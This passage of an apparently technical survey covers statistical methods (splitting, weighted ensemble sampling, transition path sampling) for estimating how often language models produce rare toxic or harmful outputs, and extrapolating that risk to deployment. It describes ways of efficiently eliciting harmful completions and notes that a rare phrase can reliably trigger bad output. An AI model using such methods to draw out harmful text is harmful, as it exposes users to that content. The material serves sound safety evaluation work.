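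$$R^{\,nV(x)/\Delta}\, e^{-nW(x)} = e^{\,n\left(\bar W(x) - W(x)\right)}, \qquad \bar W(x) = \frac{V(x)\log R}{\Delta}.$$

If $\bar W(x)$ is greater than $W(x)$, the number of copies explodes. If $\bar W(x)$ is smaller, most attempts produce no success, and the squared relative error grows at least as fast as $e^{n(W(x) - \bar W(x))}$. For example, an event that requires passing twenty levels, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million. With two copies per level, an average of one copy reaches the event, while with three, about 3,300 do.

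Even with the right balance at the starting point, copies can multiply in a region where the score improves quickly but the event remains unlikely. Dean and Dupuis prove that the number of copies stays subexponential if and only if $\bar W$ is a subsolution. Roughly, this means $\bar W$ can fall along any route by no more than the route's large-deviation rate, the rate at which the probability of following that route shrinks. A subsolution can be much easier to construct than $W$. If the subsolution also equals $W$ at the starting point, the method is asymptotically optimal.

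They also point out that splitting has an advantage over importance sampling because no run's weight can exceed 1, whereas an importance weight can be enormous. A poor score can still make splitting inaccurate. For a language model, nobody has a formula for $W$, so a developer can't check the subsolution condition in advance, but keeping the number of runs fixed at least prevents the explosion.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

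Weighted ensemble sampling does this. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other, and in October 2026 Zixuan Liu and colleagues adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with $N$ empty texts, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Extend every text by some tokens drawn from the reference model, leaving its weight unchanged.
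3. Sort the texts into bins, so that each bin holds texts with similar prospects of reaching the event.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its own texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, then divide the bin's total weight equally among the texts drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are nearly finished, complete them without resampling, and add up the weights of those in the event.

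In the three-token example, suppose $N = 100$ and the texts are sorted into bins by the number of Bs so far. After the first token, about 10 texts start with B and 90 with A. Each bin gets 50 places, so each text that starts with B now has weight $0.1/50 = 0.002$ and each of the others has weight $0.9/50 = 0.018$. Five times as many texts now start with B, but their total weight is still 0.1.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins because the sum of each text's weight times $h$, its chance of ending in the event, has expected value $p$ at every step. The sum starts at $p$. Extending the texts doesn't change its expected value, because $h$ at a prefix is the average of $h$ after the extension. Resampling doesn't change it either. A text of weight $w$ in a bin with total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places gets $n_b w/W_b$ copies on average, each of weight $W_b/n_b$, so its expected total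 weight is still $w$. At the end, $h$ is 1 for texts in the event and 0 for the rest, so the sum is the estimate. The bins and the number of places can depend on anything that has happened so far.

The choice of bins does affect the variance. For large $N$, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2/N$ with

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(h_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_b \frac{m_{k,b}^2}{a_{k,b}}\, \mathrm{Var}\left(h_{k+1} \mid \text{bin } b \text{ at stop } k\right).$$

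Here $h_k$ is the h-function at the $k$-th stop, and the last stop is the finished text. The reference model puts a text in bin $b$ with probability $m_{k,b}$, and that bin gets a share $a_{k,b}$ of the places. So a good score must group texts with similar values of $h$, but it doesn't have to predict those values. The first term doesn't depend on the bins, so if the first few tokens decide whether the event happens, and the first stop comes after them, the method can't do much better than plain sampling.

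Plain sampling has $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, which is 0.0272 in the three-token example. Stopping after each token and sorting by the number of Bs gives 0.0146, so 100 texts give an estimate as precise as about 187 plain ones would. Giving each bin an equal share wastes texts here, because after two tokens only those with exactly one B still have an uncertain outcome. Giving nearly all the places to that bin would make 100 texts as precise as about 311 plain ones. In general, a bin's best share is proportional to $m_{k,b}$ times the standard deviation of $h_{k+1}$ within the bin, but a developer would need to know $h$ to compute it.

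Adding bins can increase the estimator's variance. With equal shares, doubling the number of bins reduces the variance only if it more than halves the sum of $m_{k,b}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_{k+1} \mid b)$. Splitting a bin into two unequal parts that have the same prospects always increases the variance.

### Sorting texts by the model's internal state

Early in a story, a toxicity classifier's score for the text so far is a weak predictor of whether the story will turn toxic, because most stories that turn toxic start harmlessly. Liu and colleagues therefore sort early texts by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They average these over the tokens written so far and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar averages into bins. At a later stop they switch to the classifier. The method requires no training, but the developer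 needs access to the network's internals.

Their first test used TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, and a toxic ending with probability about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Every method got 14,336 samples per run and about 40 runs. The table compares the best version of their method with two methods that change the sampler, sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists and the altered copies of Angell and colleagues. The row for plain sampling is calculated, and the last column is derived from the spread between runs.

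| Method | Mean estimate ($10^{-5}$) | Standard deviation between runs ($10^{-5}$) | Runs that found no event | Plain samples that one sample is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Learned twists | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Altered copies | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
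| Weighted ensemble, hidden states then classifier | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

The differences between the means and the reference value are not very informative, although Liu and colleagues emphasize how close each mean is. The reference comes from about a million plain samples, which contained about 13 events, so its relative error is about 28%. The mean in the last row has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. The spread between runs is more informative, although 40 runs give only a rough estimate of it when occasional large values dominate. By this measure, the best version is about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and every other method in the table is less efficient than plain sampling.

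The table also shows that a high success rate can mislead. With the classifier alone, 97% of the finished texts were in the event, compared with 77% for the best version. Yet the estimates varied more, presumably because many of those texts were copies of a few early ones. The effective sample size was even less useful. It was highest for the random bins, at 4,085, although 91% of those runs found nothing.

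They also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to three prompts, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs. The reference probabilities, from 10,000 plain samples, were 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for harassment and 0.25% for illegal goods. The hidden-state version averaged 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31%, closer to the reference values than the other methods. Learned twists gave 0.8% for harassment and found no harmful answers about illegal goods.

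However, these events are common enough to estimate by plain sampling. With 1,024 samples, its standard deviation would be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 for the hidden-state version, which is therefore more precise only for the rarest event. Liu and colleagues also report that their method takes less time to run than methods that train a proposal, because it has nothing to train.

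Keeping the original sampler has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. In another test on stories, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. About 85% of the new probability came from outputs that the old threshold had excluded. Using only the existing samples, the two methods with changed samplers gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the reference.

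A proposal built for the old event may almost never produce the outputs that an enlarged event adds. If these outputs make up a share $\rho$ of the enlarged event and the old proposal produces them with probability $\eta$, the squared relative error from $n$ samples is at least $(\rho^2/\eta - 1)/n$. With $\rho = 0.85$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, reducing the relative error to 10% would take at least 72 million samples. The weighted ensemble can still produce every text that the reference model can write. Its old samples also give unbiased estimates for a new event, though they may contain few examples of it if the old bins did not favour the texts that lead to it.

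### Rewriting the ends of stories

Splitting works forwards from unfinished texts. Dorman and colleagues instead start from a finished text and rewrite its ending again and again. This is transition path sampling, which chemists developed to study rare changes in molecules. At each step, the algorithm cuts the current text at a random position and lets the reference model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

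$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}}))/\beta}\right),$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. The reference probabilities cancel because the reference model writes the proposed ending, so the formula contains only the rewards. For texts of fixed length, the long-run distribution of this random walk is exactly the tilted distribution, and the developer never has to train a proposal or even see token probabilities. An interface that can continue a partial text is enough.

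The experiments used TinyStories-8M, which wrote 100 tokens after a fixed opening about a rhinoceros. One reward was a readability index, capped at 15, based on word and sentence length. High values are unwanted in a model meant to write for small children. The other reward was the log-probability of the text. For each reward, the walk ran for 400,000 steps at each of ten tilt strengths in each direction, starting with the weakest.

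To get probabilities under the reference model, they pooled the samples from all the tilts. Let $\alpha_k$ be the share of samples from the tilt with coefficient $\beta_k$ and partition function $Z_k$, where a negative $\beta_k$ favours low values of $r$. The pool is a mixture of tilts, so the importance weight of a text is

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{r(y)/\beta_k}/Z_k}.$$

The partition functions $Z_j$ are unknown, but each equals the pooled average of $w(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta_j}$. Solving these equations together numerically gives the $Z_j$ up to a common factor, which the untilted samples fix. The weighted share of texts in any range of $r$ then estimates the probability of that range. This method is a form of umbrella sampling.

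Neighbouring tilts must produce some of the same texts for the data to determine the ratio of their partition functions. In the 100-token model, tilts that write B with probability 0.1 and 0.5 typically give $10 \pm 3$ and $50 \pm 5$ Bs. Adding tilts at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 fills the gap between them. Dorman and colleagues checked the overlap between neighbours, discarded the first tenth of every run, and removed tilts at which separate runs gave inconsistent results.

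The whole procedure generated about 400 million tokens for each reward, the same number as in the 4.2 million plain samples used for comparison. It gave estimates for reward ranges orders of magnitude rarer than any that plain sampling reached. In the tails, its 96% confidence intervals, computed by resampling whole runs, were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from plain sampling.

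The narrow intervals may understate the error in the tail estimates. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, and the changes were often about half the width of the interval. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Resampling the runs also can't reveal a kind of text that every run missed.

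Strongly tilted runs often got stuck. In one story with a very high readability index, the rhinoceros had a friend called "Trurururu", and the text then repeated "ru" dozens of times. Almost any new ending would have lowered the index, so the algorithm rejected nearly all of them. Early tokens are especially hard to change, because a cut near the start throws away nearly everything that made the text extreme. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, or exchanging texts between runs with strong and weak tilts.

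They also warn against pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose an event has probability $10^{-6}$ and a reward of 1. Giving it half the probability in the tilted distribution requires $1/\beta \approx 13.8$, and the walk then accepts only about one in a million proposed moves out of the event. Like the cross-entropy method, the walk also has no guidance until it first reaches the event. A graded reward can help with both problems if it rises before the event occurs.

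Yang and colleagues tested their method, Iterative Unalignment, on events whose probabilities they knew independently. It gave estimates for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to the walk's small changes, which rarely take it to an isolated group of texts. They also object that Dorman and colleagues checked their results only against plain sampling, which leaves the estimates for the rarest events unverified.

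The second criticism is right, and it applies to the estimates that make the method attractive. How much the failed test counts against path sampling in general depends on the number of steps and on the score. If the event is that a particular word appears, a walk makes steady progress only if the score ranks stories without the word by how close they are to containing it. The readability index avoids this problem because almost every rewrite changes it slightly.

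### From tested prompts to deployment

Each of these estimates covers one prompt, but a deployed model answers millions of different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad output separately for many test prompts, including on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They then model the distribution of these risks and extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the even riskier ones that a larger group of users would send. Angell and colleagues instead based their forecasts on the distribution of risks they had already measured.

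Any such extrapolation assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the tested prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output. If the share of prompts above a given risk falls tenfold whenever that risk rises tenfold, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a chance of about one in a thousand. If the share falls a hundredfold instead, the chance will be about one in 30,000. In the test data, the main sign of this difference is the risk of the tenth-riskiest prompt, which is about a tenth of the highest risk in the first case and about a third in the second. An estimator that misses some of the ways a bad output can happen can easily distort that ratio.

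A rare kind of prompt can also break the pattern. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that nearly always triggers the bad output, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts contains it, but a million prompts from users would include about ten that do.
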